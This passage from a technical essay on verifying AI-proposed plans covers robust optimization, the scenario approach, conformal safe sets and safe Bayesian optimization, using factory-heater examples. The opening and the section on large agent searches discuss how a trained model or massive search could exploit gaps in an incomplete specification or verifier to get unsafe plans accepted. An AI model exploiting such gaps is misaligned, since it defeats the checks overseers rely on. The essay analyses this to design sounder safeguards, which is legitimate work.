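None of these checks was a sound proof of safety. The tests sampled a few cases, and a verifier that covers every case would have closed many of the gaps. But a formal specification can also be incomplete, like the one that accepted an empty list as the common elements of two lists. These results suggest that a trained model would probably learn to return the empty list, particularly if the correct solution were hard to find.

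### Ten thousand agents and one proof

In September 2026, OpenAI showed how much search a laboratory can now direct at a problem whose answer a formal checker can verify. One of the Millennium Prize problems is to determine whether an initially smooth flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 AI agents working at the same time proved that it can, under a smooth outside force. The agents took 88 hours, sent one another 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models write in.

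OpenAI set some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. It later shared each group's most useful ideas with the others. When about 100 agents solved a related problem without viscosity in about 50 hours, OpenAI moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution. Because this kind of search builds on partial results, it can get much further than the same number of independent attempts.

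OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). In the blog post *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all its target problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The share for Navier–Stokes would be about $6.5 million. Smaller searches are already cheap. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent less than $2,000 each to solve ten problems that had seen no progress on their main result for at least a decade. It does not report how many other problems OpenAI tried and failed to solve.

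In the Navier–Stokes run, the agents finished their proof before another model translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. The translation took a further 17 hours. The agents were therefore not attacking a checker, and they had little to gain from a gap in one, because the statement was fixed in advance, any valid proof would do, and no profit term favoured one valid proof over another. The result is strong evidence about how much search is available, but no evidence that such a search would exploit a world model.

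The factory example gives an idea of what the same effort could do to a less reliable check. If each heating plan took 10,000 tokens, 130 billion tokens would be enough for 13 million plans. If all of them were as unsafe as the plans in that example, with the same independent errors, the verifier would almost certainly accept thousands. Requiring three degrees of predicted slack would cut the chance of accepting even one to about 1.3%. A modest margin can therefore offset a very large search when the errors are like these, but not when there is a mistake like the wrongly entered vent.

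### Which systems come close to the argmax

An explicit solver finds the highest-scoring plan whenever it can solve the problem exactly, as it usually can for a linear plan. On problems that nobody can write as simple equations, large teams of agents that share results and receive numerical feedback come closest to a solver. They may still miss the highest-scoring plan by a wide margin, but with a budget like OpenAI's they could find unsafe plans that a human reviewer would never consider.

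A sampling loop is harder to classify because how close it comes to a limit depends on the proposer's ordinary plans. If those plans already fall on both sides of the limit, the loop comes close to it. Otherwise, it may need an impractical number of samples. A model that makes one proposal, without having trained on the verifier's outputs or on verified profit, is far from the argmax. Reinforcement learning on verified profit can bring the same model much closer, even though the deployed system still makes only one proposal.

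How hard the search is therefore depends on the whole system, including its training, and it can increase while the verifier stays the same. If the designers measured the error rate with ten retries, an operator who allows 1,000 is running the system under different conditions. A safety case that relies on weak search has to state how many proposals, how much reasoning and what feedback the system may use, and engineers have to repeat their measurements when any of these increases.

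## Robust optimization with an uncertainty set

The heater can run safely even if nobody knows its coefficient exactly. If engineers can establish only that each unit of output warms the room by between 5.7 and 6.3 degrees, an optimizer can look for the most profitable output that keeps the room at or below 80 degrees for every coefficient in that range. The highest coefficient warms the room the most, so the condition is 20 + 6.3*x* ≤ 80. The best output falls from 10 to 9.52, and the profit falls by 4.8%, from 100 to 95.2.

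The range from 5.7 to 6.3 is an *uncertainty set*, the range of model values against which a solution must stay safe. *Robust optimization* replaces the original problem with its *robust counterpart*:

maximize *f*(*x*) subject to *g*ᵢ(*x*, *u*) ≤ 0 for every *i* and every *u* in the uncertainty set *U*.

If the objective also depends on *u*, the optimizer maximizes the objective's lowest value over the set, which is the value it can guarantee. A. L. Soyster proposed an early version in 1973, and the general theory dates from the mid-1990s. Dalrymple and colleagues follow the same idea when their world model returns a set of possibilities and the verifier checks all of them.

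### One linear limit with many coefficients

A range of values contains infinitely many coefficients, so the robust counterpart has infinitely many constraints. For a linear limit, they reduce to one. Suppose the limit is *a*₁*x*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*x*ₙ ≤ *b*, and each coefficient *a*ⱼ may differ from its estimate *ā*ⱼ by up to δⱼ. An error in *a*ⱼ does the most harm when it adds δⱼ|*x*ⱼ| to the left-hand side. The limit therefore holds for every combination of coefficients exactly when

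*ā*₁*x*₁ + … + *ā*ₙ*x*ₙ + δ₁|*x*₁| + … + δₙ|*x*ₙ| ≤ *b*.

This version, with *interval uncertainty*, protects against all *n* errors being at their worst at the same time. If the errors are independent, that is very unlikely when *n* is large. *Ellipsoidal uncertainty* leaves out the most extreme combinations. Write each error as δⱼζⱼ and require that ζ₁² + … + ζₙ² ≤ Ω², so that a few errors can be large or many can be small. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the errors can then add at most Ω√(δ₁²*x*₁² + … + δₙ²*x*ₙ²), and the limit becomes

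*ā*₁*x*₁ + … + *ā*ₙ*x*ₙ + Ω√(δ₁²*x*₁² + … + δₙ²*x*ₙ²) ≤ *b*.

If the errors are independent and symmetrically distributed within their intervals, a given plan that meets this condition breaks the true limit with probability at most e^(−Ω²/2). With Ω = 5.3, that is less than one in a million.

Suppose the factory replaces its heater with 100 small ones, and the model may misjudge the warming from each by up to 0.1 degrees. Interval uncertainty requires 100 × 0.1 = 10 degrees of slack, while ellipsoidal uncertainty with Ω = 5.3 requires 5.3 × √(100 × 0.1²) = 5.3 degrees.

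With a single uncertain coefficient, the same ellipsoid would be 5.3 times as wide as the interval. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's *Robust linear Optimization* therefore recommends keeping only the part of the ellipsoid inside the intervals, which preserves the probability bound.

A computer can solve both versions efficiently for linear limits. For some quadratic limits, finding the exact robust solution is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski then use an approximation that may reject a robust plan but never accepts one that isn't robust. For convex quadratic limits with interval uncertainty, any plan it rejects would fail if the errors could be about 1.57 times as large.

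### The budget of uncertainty

In *The Price of Robustness*, Bertsimas and Sim (2001) choose a number Γ, the *budget of uncertainty*, and protect against any Γ of the *n* coefficients reaching their worst values. The required slack is the sum of the Γ largest terms δⱼ|*x*ⱼ|. A budget of zero gives the nominal problem, and a budget of *n* gives interval uncertainty.

The Γ largest terms depend on the plan, which seems to make the problem hard. But their sum equals the smallest value that

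Γ*z* + max(0, δ₁|*x*₁| − *z*) + … + max(0, δₙ|*x*ₙ| − *z*)

can take for any *z* ≥ 0. The solver can treat *z* as one more variable, and the problem stays linear. This is a practical advantage over ellipsoids when a plan includes discrete choices, because solvers handle those much better in linear problems.

More than Γ coefficients may be wrong, but independent errors partly cancel. The table shows the budget that keeps the probability of breaking the limit below 1% if the errors are independent and symmetric.

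| Uncertain coefficients in the limit | Budget Γ | Share of the coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 8.2 | 82% |
| 100 | 24.3 | 24% |
| 200 | 33.9 | 17% |
| 2,000 | 105 | 5% |

Bertsimas and Sim tested the method on a cargo problem with 200 items, each with a weight that could be off by 10%. Without protection, the best load was worth 5,592. Full protection reduced this by 5.5%, whereas a budget of 36.8 reduced it by 1.54% and kept the chance of overloading below 0.6%. The method helped much less on PILOT4, the linear program in which tiny errors had caused huge violations. With errors of up to 2%, full protection worsened the objective by 7.1%, and accepting a 2.3% chance of violation lowered this only to 6.9%. Each limit in PILOT4 has at most 29 uncertain coefficients, so their errors do little to cancel each other out.

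### What the smaller sets assume

Ellipsoids and budgets need less slack than intervals because they rely on errors cancelling. If the 100 small heaters share a single error, perhaps because engineers tested them all with the same faulty thermometer, the errors don't cancel. Suppose the shared error is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1 degrees per heater. The total error has a 23.5% chance of exceeding 5.3 degrees, instead of less than one in a million. Bertsimas and Sim deal with known dependence by applying the budget to the sources of error, but a single source still requires protection against its full range.

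The optimizer's choice of plan can also undermine the probability bound. Suppose each of the 100 errors is either 0.1 or −0.1. Then every ζⱼ² is 1 and their sum is 100, far above the ellipsoid's limit of 5.3² ≈ 28, so the true coefficients are never inside the ellipsoid. A plan chosen independently of the errors is still safe with near certainty because most of the errors cancel, but the guarantee doesn't cover all plans at once.

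Suppose the factory can choose 100 heaters out of 200 that earn the same and actually warm the room equally. Each measurement of their warming is 0.1 degrees too high or too low, with equal probability. To stay under the temperature limit, an optimizer picks the heaters with the lowest measurements, so nearly all the heaters it picks have underestimated warming, as in the optimizer's curse. The total error is then close to 10 degrees, more than the 5.3 degrees of slack. Interval uncertainty would have given the factory 10 degrees of slack, which is enough for any choice of heaters.

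### The antenna

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's best-known example is an antenna made of 40 concentric rings. Its *diagram*, a function that determines how sensitive the antenna is in each direction, is a weighted sum of the diagrams of the rings. The designer chooses the 40 weights. The diagram must stay between 0.9 and 1 for directions from 77 to 90 degrees above the plane of the rings. Between 0 and 70 degrees, its largest absolute value, called the *sidelobe level*, should be as small as possible, so that the antenna picks up little from the side.

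The nominal design has a sidelobe level of 0.018. But the weights correspond to physical devices, which nobody can build perfectly. In 100 trials, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski changed each weight at random by up to 0.1%. The sidelobe level rose to between 97 and 536, at least 5,000 times the planned value, which makes the antenna useless.

As in PILOT4, huge terms nearly cancel. In some direction, the absolute values of the rings' contributions add up to at least 536,000. The robust counterpart requires slack that grows with the size of the contributions, even when they cancel, which discourages such designs. For contributions this large, the interval version would require a slack of more than 500, which is impossible in a diagram that must stay between 0.9 and 1.

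The table compares the sidelobe levels of three designs. Both robust designs allow for errors of up to 0.1%.

| Design | No errors | Errors up to 0.1% | Errors up to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
| Ellipsoidal | 0.065 | 0.065 to 0.066 | 0.066 to 0.071 |
| Interval | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.108 to 0.115 |

Errors of 2%, twenty times as large as planned for, hardly affected the robust designs. The ellipsoidal design missed its limits in the main directions by at most 0.009, and the interval design always met them. But no guarantee covers errors of that size, and the test used only 100 random samples.

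### The drug factory

A robust solution can also be a different kind of plan. In *Robust Linear Optimization*, a company makes a drug whose active agent can be extracted from either of two raw materials. A kilogram of the first costs $100 and contains 0.01 grams of the agent. A kilogram of the second costs $199.90 and contains 0.02 grams, so its agent is slightly cheaper per gram. The nominal solution uses only the second material and has a projected profit of $8,820.

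The agent content of the first material can vary by 0.5% and that of the second by 2%. If the second material contains 2% less of the agent than expected, the company has to reduce output by 2%, which cuts the profit by about 21% because it has already paid for the material. If the content is equally likely to be 2% too high or too low, the average profit is about 11% less than planned.

The robust solution uses only the first material and guarantees a profit of $8,295. This is 6% less than the profit calculated for the nominal plan, but more than that plan earns on average. In the worst case, a gram of the agent costs about $10,050 from the first material and $10,199 from the second.

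Adding a safety margin to the nominal plan would have been a poor substitute for robust optimization. If the company kept the second material and bought enough of it to cover a 2% shortfall, its profit would be about $6,900. By the nominal figures, the second material earns only about $48 more than the first, and the nominal optimizer chose the riskier material for that small difference. Designers who optimize first and add protection afterwards may therefore give up much more for safety than those who include the uncertainty from the start.

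### The price of robustness

Bertsimas and Sim call the loss in the objective the *price of robustness*. *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (2025) defines it more precisely as how much worse the robust solution performs than the nominal one when the nominal values are correct. This loss is 4.8% for the heater and 6% for the drug factory. For the antenna, the best theoretical sidelobe level rises from 0.018 to 0.065, but this comparison overstates the loss because nobody could have built an antenna that achieves 0.018.

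Protecting against more uncertainty does not always cost more. *Robust Procurement Planning for Community Choice Aggregators* (2026) applies an uncertainty budget to market prices in electricity planning. As the budget grows, the worst-case price adjustment first rises and then falls, because the plan relies less on the market. As in the drug factory example, changing the plan avoids part of the uncertainty.

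### Whether the set contains the truth

The robust optimum usually lies on a boundary too, for the same reasons as before. The boundary is that of a smaller permitted set, which contains only the outputs that are safe for every model in the uncertainty set. At an output of 9.52, the estimated coefficient of 6 gives 77.1 degrees, which is 2.9 degrees below the limit. A coefficient of 6.3 gives 80 degrees, and any higher coefficient overheats the room.

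If the true coefficient is 6.5, the room reaches 81.9 degrees with the robust solution and 85 with the nominal one, so the robust solution reduces the harm but doesn't prevent it. In *Selected Topics in Robust Convex Optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski state the underlying assumption that the decision maker takes responsibility for the consequences "when, and only when, the actual data is within this set".

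The safety of the plan therefore depends on whether the uncertainty set contains the true model, or one that predicts outcomes no better than the real ones for the permitted plans. This still helps, because engineers can often justify an upper bound on a coefficient when they can't determine its exact value. It also makes explicit which claim needs evidence. But a range for one coefficient doesn't cover errors in the model's structure, such as overlooking a ventilation fan that shuts off at 75 degrees.

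A slightly wrong set can still be much better than none. *Robust Radiotherapy Planning with Spatially Based Uncertainty Sets* (2024) tested robust treatment plans made with the wrong set parameters. Their doses were often nearly as even as those from plans made with the right parameters, and more even than those from the nominal plan. But a badly chosen set can do harm. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2025) gives an inventory example in which a probability distribution is uncertain. One set raises the best order from 24 units to 44, and another lowers it to 18. The order of 18 is more fragile than the nominal order of 24 when demand is unusually high.

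Designers can also restrict what happens outside the set. In Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's *globalized* robust counterpart, the limit must hold throughout a normal range, and beyond that range the violation may grow at most in proportion to the distance from it. For example, the heater's designers could allow at most 9 degrees of overheating for each unit by which the coefficient exceeds 6.3. Each unit adds *x* degrees, so the output *x* can't exceed 9. At that output, a coefficient of 6.5 gives a safe 78.5 degrees.

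### When protection costs too much

Enlarging the set to allow for doubts about it can make the solution useless. *Reducing conservatism in Robust Optimization* (Roos and den Hertog, 2018) reports that protecting the NETLIB programs against errors of 0.1% worsened the objective only slightly, but protecting them against errors of 1% worsened it by as much as 10% in some cases. Some robust problems have no solution. *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization* (2026) explains that if an ellipsoid is so large that it includes zero or negative values for quantities known to be positive, the robust solution may be to do nothing.

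The shape of the uncertainty set can matter as much as its size. In *Robust Linear Optimization*, an investor chooses among 300 assets, with expected returns rising from 4% for a bank account to 100% for the riskiest asset. With interval uncertainty, the investor puts everything in the bank because every other asset could return less. With ellipsoidal uncertainty, the investor spreads the money widely and earns at least 57% in each of 10,000 simulations. But the simulated returns were independent, and if all the assets could crash together, the bank account might be the right choice.

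Some of the conservatism comes from fixing every decision in advance. Suppose a cold spell can hit either of two hospitals but not both, and the operator has one spare heater. An operator who waits to see which hospital is hit can protect it, but no fixed placement works in both cases. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs* gives a small linear program of this kind, which has a solution for every value of the data but no robust solution.

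*Adjustable* robust optimization chooses rules that set decisions based on the data, rather than choosing fixed decisions. The best rule is usually too hard to compute, so Ben-Tal and Nemirovski often restrict the search to rules that are linear in the data. If the factory can measure the coefficient *a* before setting the heater, it could use the rule *x* = 10 − (5/3)(*a* − 6). The predicted temperature is then 80 − (5/3)(*a* − 6)², which never exceeds 80. The profit ranges from 95 to 105 depending on the coefficient, compared with 95.2 for the fixed robust output. This approach works only if the system can wait for the measurement before acting.

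Roos and den Hertog instead relax the requirement that every limit hold for every model in the set. They cap the worst-case expected total violation and require the plan to meet every limit at the estimated values. In tests on 61 NETLIB programs with 1% errors in the limits, accepting a 1% worse objective removed more than 90% of the worst-case expected violation in 47 of them. That trade is attractive for a budget or a delivery target, but if the limit is there for safety, the remaining violation may cause the accident it was supposed to prevent.

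Other methods help designers who don't know how large the set should be. *Compromise Solutions for Robust Combinatorial Optimization with Variable-Sized Uncertainty* (2016) looks for a solution that performs well on average over all sizes. *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2023) describes *robust satisficing*, which starts from an acceptable cost and finds the largest set the plan can withstand. If a profit of 90 is acceptable, the factory can run the heater at 9 and tolerate any coefficient up to 6.67. Engineers can then judge whether a higher coefficient is plausible. But the profit target determines the protection, so a target of 99 would leave the factory safe only up to a coefficient of 6.06.

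Recent work tries to remove the parts of the set that most increase the worst-case loss. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) learns a set whose shape suits the decision. In one comparison, three sets each contained the true values 85% of the time, but the learned set led to a smaller worst-case loss. A safety case would need much higher coverage, and would have to show that the cases where the true values fall outside the set aren't the dangerous ones.

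Sturt (2026), in *The Value of Human Expertise*, removes models that conflict with people's knowledge. In an invented example, the best selection of products a shop's manager has offered earns $21 per customer. No other selection earns more under every model of customer choice that fits the sales data. Under some of those models, however, the manager overlooked a far better selection. If the shop's owners believe the manager came within 30% of the best possible revenue, they can discard these models, and a new selection then guarantees about $22.10 per customer.

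Sturt also calculates that if the belief is wrong, the new selection earns at most 2.4% less than the old one. But if designers discard a model from a safety limit, that model may be the true one, and the harm may have no upper bound. Robust optimization lets designers choose a separate uncertainty set for each constraint and for the objective. They could therefore use expert beliefs to narrow the range of possible profits and still require the safety limit to hold for every model that the evidence hasn't ruled out.

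## Constraints learned from data and distributionally robust optimization

Robust optimization protects a plan only if the uncertainty set contains the true parameter values. Engineers often have only measurements to base that set on, and an unlucky batch can make it too small. A guarantee based on data can therefore hold only with some probability, and what the guarantee means depends on what that probability refers to.

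Let *V* be a verified set that some procedure builds from random data, and let δ be a small number such as 5%. A *pointwise* guarantee limits the chance of wrongly accepting any one output:

P(*x* is in *V*) ≤ δ for each unsafe output *x*.

A *set-wide* guarantee covers the whole set at once:

P(*V* contains no unsafe output) ≥ 1 − δ.

Under a set-wide guarantee, an optimizer can choose an unsafe output only if *V* contains one, so the chosen output is unsafe with probability at most δ, for any objective and any amount of search. A pointwise guarantee does not ensure this, because the optimizer chooses after the data has determined *V*. In the earlier factory example, the optimizer chose an unsafe plan 74% of the time, although any given unsafe plan had very little chance of being accepted.

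Related errors can make an unsafe choice more likely. Suppose there are 20 unsafe plans, and every batch of data makes exactly one of them look safe, each equally often. Each unsafe plan then passes only 5% of the time, but if the unsafe plans are also the most profitable, the optimizer always chooses whichever one passes.

### Guaranteeing the output

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) met this problem in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, while designing learning algorithms that let users define undesirable behavior. They considered letting an algorithm return any solution it could confidently call safe from the data. They rejected this because, with *K* possible solutions, the chance of returning an unsafe one can be as high as δ*K*, or 100% if δ*K* is larger than 1. This follows from Boole's inequality, under which the probability of at least one of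 several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. The example with 20 plans reaches that maximum.

They instead place the requirement on the solution that the algorithm returns:

P(*g*(*a*(*D*)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here *D* is the data, *a*(*D*) is the solution that algorithm *a* returns, and *g* measures undesirable behaviour, where positive values are unacceptable. This guarantee is weaker than a guarantee for the whole set, but it covers the only solution that anyone will use.

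Their algorithms meet the requirement by splitting the data, using the first part to choose a candidate and the second to test it. Because the second part had no influence on the choice, the candidate can be treated as if it were fixed in advance, and a pointwise test is enough. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". If engineers then proposed new candidates until one passed, they would weaken the guarantee, because the risk can reach *k*δ after *k* attempts.

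In one experiment, the algorithms predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams. Standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. UMass' *AI Safety*, a web page about the project, puts the difference at about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. The new algorithms kept it within the required 0.05.

In another experiment, an algorithm adjusted the insulin doses of a simulated patient with diabetes and was not allowed to make low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm often broke this rule, even though its objective penalized low blood sugar. The new algorithm did not break it in any trial, and it found better doses with one to five months of data. Thomas and colleagues note that some of their algorithms use approximate statistical tests, such as Student's *t*-test, so the stated probability for those algorithms is only approximate.

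### Conformal safe sets

*Conformal prediction* turns a record of past errors into a safety margin. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026) uses it to steer a robot, which balances on a ball, around moving obstacles. The method sorts *n* past errors in predicting an obstacle's position from smallest to largest and uses the one ranked (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the margin. With 99 errors and an α of 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest error.

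Suppose the next error is *exchangeable* with the recorded ones, meaning that every order of the 100 errors is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it stays within the margin at least 95% of the time. This guarantee holds for any predictor and any error distribution.

The guarantee covers one prediction at a time. To cover all the steps of a plan, *Safe-Ballbot* divides α by the number of steps, which requires larger margins. For ten steps and a total α of 5%, each step gets 0.5%, and the method needs at least 199 recorded errors.

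Covering every plan an optimizer might choose also requires a larger margin than covering a single plan. If the temperature errors of 1,000 heating plans are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one degree, a margin of 1.6 degrees covers any one plan with 95% probability. Covering all 1,000 at once with the same probability takes 3.9 degrees. Engineers could find that margin by recording the largest error among all the plans each day and applying conformal prediction to those maximums. They would need to know what temperature every plan would have produced, including plans nobody ran.

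*Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026), from September, addresses the set-wide problem directly. Let *X* be what the system knows before it decides, *Y* what it learns only afterwards, and *A*(*X*, *Y*) the set of decisions that really meet the constraints. The method uses past pairs of *X* and *Y*, together with a trained predictor of *Y*, to build a set *D*(*X*) with

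P(*D*(*X*) ⊆ *A*(*X*, *Y*)) ≥ 1 − α.

This guarantee covers any solution that an optimizer picks from *D*(*X*). In collision avoidance, for instance, *D*(*X*) is a region where, with high probability, every path avoids the obstacles. An empty set would also satisfy the guarantee, so the difficulty is making *D*(*X*) large enough to be useful.

The method assumes that the pairs are independent, that they come from the same distribution as the new case, and that *Y* determines which decisions were safe. If *Y* is the outdoor temperature, engineers can work out afterwards which heating plans would have kept the room below 80 degrees. They can't work this out from the records if the unknown is how the room behaves at outputs nobody has tried.

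The probability is also an average over cases. With an α of 5%, the set could be wrong on the coldest 5% of days and right on the rest. If an AI system chose when to run the factory and found those cold days the most profitable, the selection problem would return.

*Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) builds conformal margins into the constraints of an optimization problem. Its proof needs the extra assumption that passing these constraints doesn't systematically change how often the margins are large enough. The experiment by Thind and colleagues casts doubt on this assumption, because their margins were too small much more often at points an optimizer chose than at random ones.

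### The scenario approach

The *scenario approach* gives a guarantee for the optimum without setting any data aside. The optimizer must satisfy the constraint for each of *N* recorded conditions, or *scenarios*. The *risk* of the resulting plan is the probability that a new scenario from the same distribution breaks the constraint.

Suppose the heater's coefficient varies from day to day with the draughts, and engineers have recorded it on *N* days. The highest output that would have been safe on all of them is 60 divided by the largest recorded coefficient. The risk that this output is unsafe on another day exceeds 1% only if none of the *N* recorded coefficients fell in the highest 1% of the distribution, which has a probability of 0.99^*N*. With 1,146 days, this probability is less than one in 100,000, whatever the distribution's shape.

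*The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* (Campi and Garatti, 2008) extends this to plans with many settings. A scenario is a *support constraint* if removing it would change the optimum. A convex problem with *d* settings has at most *d* support constraints, so the other scenarios act as a test the plan has passed.

Take any *d* scenarios and suppose the optimum for them has a risk above ε. The chance that it also satisfies the remaining *N* − *d* scenarios is at most (1 − ε)^(*N* − *d*). The optimizer could end up with any group of *d* scenarios as its supports, so an earlier bound multiplied this chance by the number of possible groups. Campi and Garatti prove a much tighter one:

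P(risk > ε) ≤ Σ C(*N*, *i*) ε^*i* (1 − ε)^(*N* − *i*), summed from *i* = 0 to *d* − 1.

C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* scenarios from *N*. The right-hand side is the probability of getting fewer than *d* heads in *N* tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. The bound is exact for convex problems that always have *d* support constraints, so it cannot be improved for convex problems in general.

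Their numerical example is to find the narrowest strip, measured vertically, that contains 1,650 random points in a plane. The three variables are the strip's slope, height and width. The formula gives a confidence of about 99.999% that the strip will contain at least 99% of future points. The earlier bound only limited the probability of failure to at most 48.4, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

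The number of scenarios needed grows with the number of settings and the safety required. For ten settings and the same confidence, limiting the risk to 1% takes 2,942 scenarios, and limiting it to 0.1% takes 29,513. Limiting it to one in a million would take about 30 million, which is practical for a simulator but not for a factory that records one scenario a day.

A plan with many settings may have few support constraints. *Scen-Opt* (Wooding, Garatti and colleagues, 2026) presents software that solves the problem, counts the scenarios that determine the solution and calculates a risk bound from that count. For a plan with 100 settings, 1,000 scenarios and 99.999% confidence, Campi and Garatti's formula gives a bound of about 14.5% before the problem is solved. If three scenarios turn out to determine the plan, the later formula gives 2.2%, and with ten it gives 3.5%. Even if no scenario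 affects the plan, the bound is 1.4%, because a rare condition may be missing from the records.

In non-convex problems, the scenarios that determine the solution are harder to find. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) points out that they can include scenarios with slack. In the earlier factory example, suppose profit has a high peak at an output of 14 and a lower one at 5, and a single very hot day in the records rules out the high peak. That day has plenty of slack at the optimum of 5, but removing it would move the optimum to 14.

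### A ball of distributions

*Distributionally robust optimization* replaces the uncertainty set of possible values with a set of possible probability distributions. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, use all distributions within some distance *r* of the recorded data. They look for the plan with the lowest expected cost under the worst of these:

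minimize over *x* the maximum of E_*Q*[*h*(*x*, ξ)] over all distributions *Q* within *r* of the data.

Here *h* is the cost and ξ stands for the uncertain quantities. The *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves.

If the cost is 1 when the room overheats and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the probability of overheating. Suppose every measurement of the heater's coefficient gave exactly 6, and *r* is 0.003. At an output of *x*, the room overheats if the coefficient exceeds 60/*x*. Moving a share *p* of the probability from 6 to just above 60/*x* takes *p*(60/*x* − 6) of work, so the worst-case probability of overheating is 0.003/(60/*x* − 6), capped at 1.

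| Output | Coefficient above which the room overheats | Worst-case probability of overheating |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 100% |
| 9.9 | 6.06 | 5% |
| 9.8 | 6.12 | 2.5% |
| 9.52 | 6.3 | 1% |
| 9 | 6.67 | 0.45% |

The worst distribution differs by row because it puts the moved probability just past the point where that row's plan fails. A plan without slack is certain to fail under the worst distribution for any *r* above zero, since a tiny shift of all the probability is enough. An operator who accepts a 1% risk would run the heater at 9.52.

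These figures provide a guarantee only if the ball contains the true distribution. When it does, the worst-case cost is at least the true expected cost for every plan, including the chosen one. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn calculate a radius for which the ball contains the true distribution with any desired probability. With *m* > 2 uncertain quantities, that radius eventually shrinks in proportion to *N*^(−1/*m*), so halving it with ten uncertain quantities would take 1,024 times as much data. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) derives a rule for the radius that avoids this dependence on *m*.

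*Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Approximate AC-OPF with Wasserstein Metric* (2017), a paper on running power grids, quotes a simpler formula,

*r* = *W*√((2/*N*) log(1/(1 − β))),

where *W* is the width of the range of possible values and β is the confidence. If the heater's coefficient must lie between 5.7 and 6.3, then *W* is 0.6, and 100 measurements give a radius of 0.147 at 95% confidence. Reducing it to 0.003 takes about 240,000 measurements. With fewer, the operator could not go above 9.52 at a 1% risk, and ordinary robust optimization already permits that output with no risk at all. The paper reports the same difficulty: with a reasonable amount of data, the formula was too conservative to gain much over robust optimization. It therefore estimates part of the formula from the data.

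Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn also find their own radius too cautious in practice. They recommend choosing one by cross-validation, that is, by trying several and keeping the one that works best on held-out data. But *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) notes that a heuristic radius lacks the high-probability guarantee. A verifier therefore can't base a proof on it, even though it may produce better plans on average.

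### Safe Bayesian optimization

The methods so far start from a fixed dataset. *Safe Bayesian optimization* instead collects data by running experiments, and is designed to avoid unsafe ones while learning. Researchers have used it to tune robot controllers and electrical stimulation of the brain. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an early version of Thomas and colleagues' paper, treats one form of the method as a special case of their framework.

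*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) examines SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm. SafeOpt starts with a few inputs known to be safe. After each measurement, it adds every input that must also be safe if the unknown function can't change faster than a known rate. Among the safe inputs that might be the best so far or might enlarge the safe set, it then tests the one where the function's value is most uncertain.

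Suppose each unit of the heater's output adds 6.3 degrees, but engineers know only that it adds at most 7 and that the thermometer is accurate to within one degree. At an output of 8, the thermometer shows 70.4 degrees, so the room is at most at 71.4, which is 8.6 degrees below the 80-degree limit. The engineers can therefore add 8.6/7 = 1.23 units, and the safe set grows to 9.23. If the thermometer happens to be exact, the next measurement extends the set to 9.35, and later ones bring it close to 9.37, still below the true limit of 9.52. If the engineers had wrongly assumed a maximum of 5 degrees per unit, the first step would have allowed an output of 9.72, where the room reaches 81 degrees.

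SafeOpt also needs to estimate the function between measurements. It does this with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a standard deviation for every input. The safety proof requires the true function to stay within a certain number of standard deviations of the prediction at every input in every round. Calculating that number requires an upper bound on the function's *norm*, which measures how strongly the function varies relative to the model's assumptions.

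Engineers rarely have such a bound. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that nobody currently knows how to derive one from typical engineering knowledge. Every implementation Fiedler and colleagues knew of used a rule of thumb instead, such as two standard deviations. To test this practice, they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function with a norm of 10.

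| How SafeOpt set its error band | Runs with an unsafe experiment, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Two standard deviations | 2,862 |
| Formula with the correct norm | 0 |
| Formula with an assumed norm of 2.5 | 1,338 |

The formula was supposed to keep unsafe runs below 1%, or 100 in 10,000. It did much better than that with the correct norm and 13 times worse with the wrong one. The proof was valid in both cases, but its assumption was false when the norm was wrong.

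Assuming a very large norm doesn't solve the problem, because the error band may become so wide that the safe set stops growing. *PACSBO* (2024) estimates the norm from the data as it arrives. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) instead keeps the share of unsafe experiments below a chosen target, even if the model's smoothness assumptions are wrong. The target was 30% in one of its tests, which would be acceptable only where a failed experiment does little harm.

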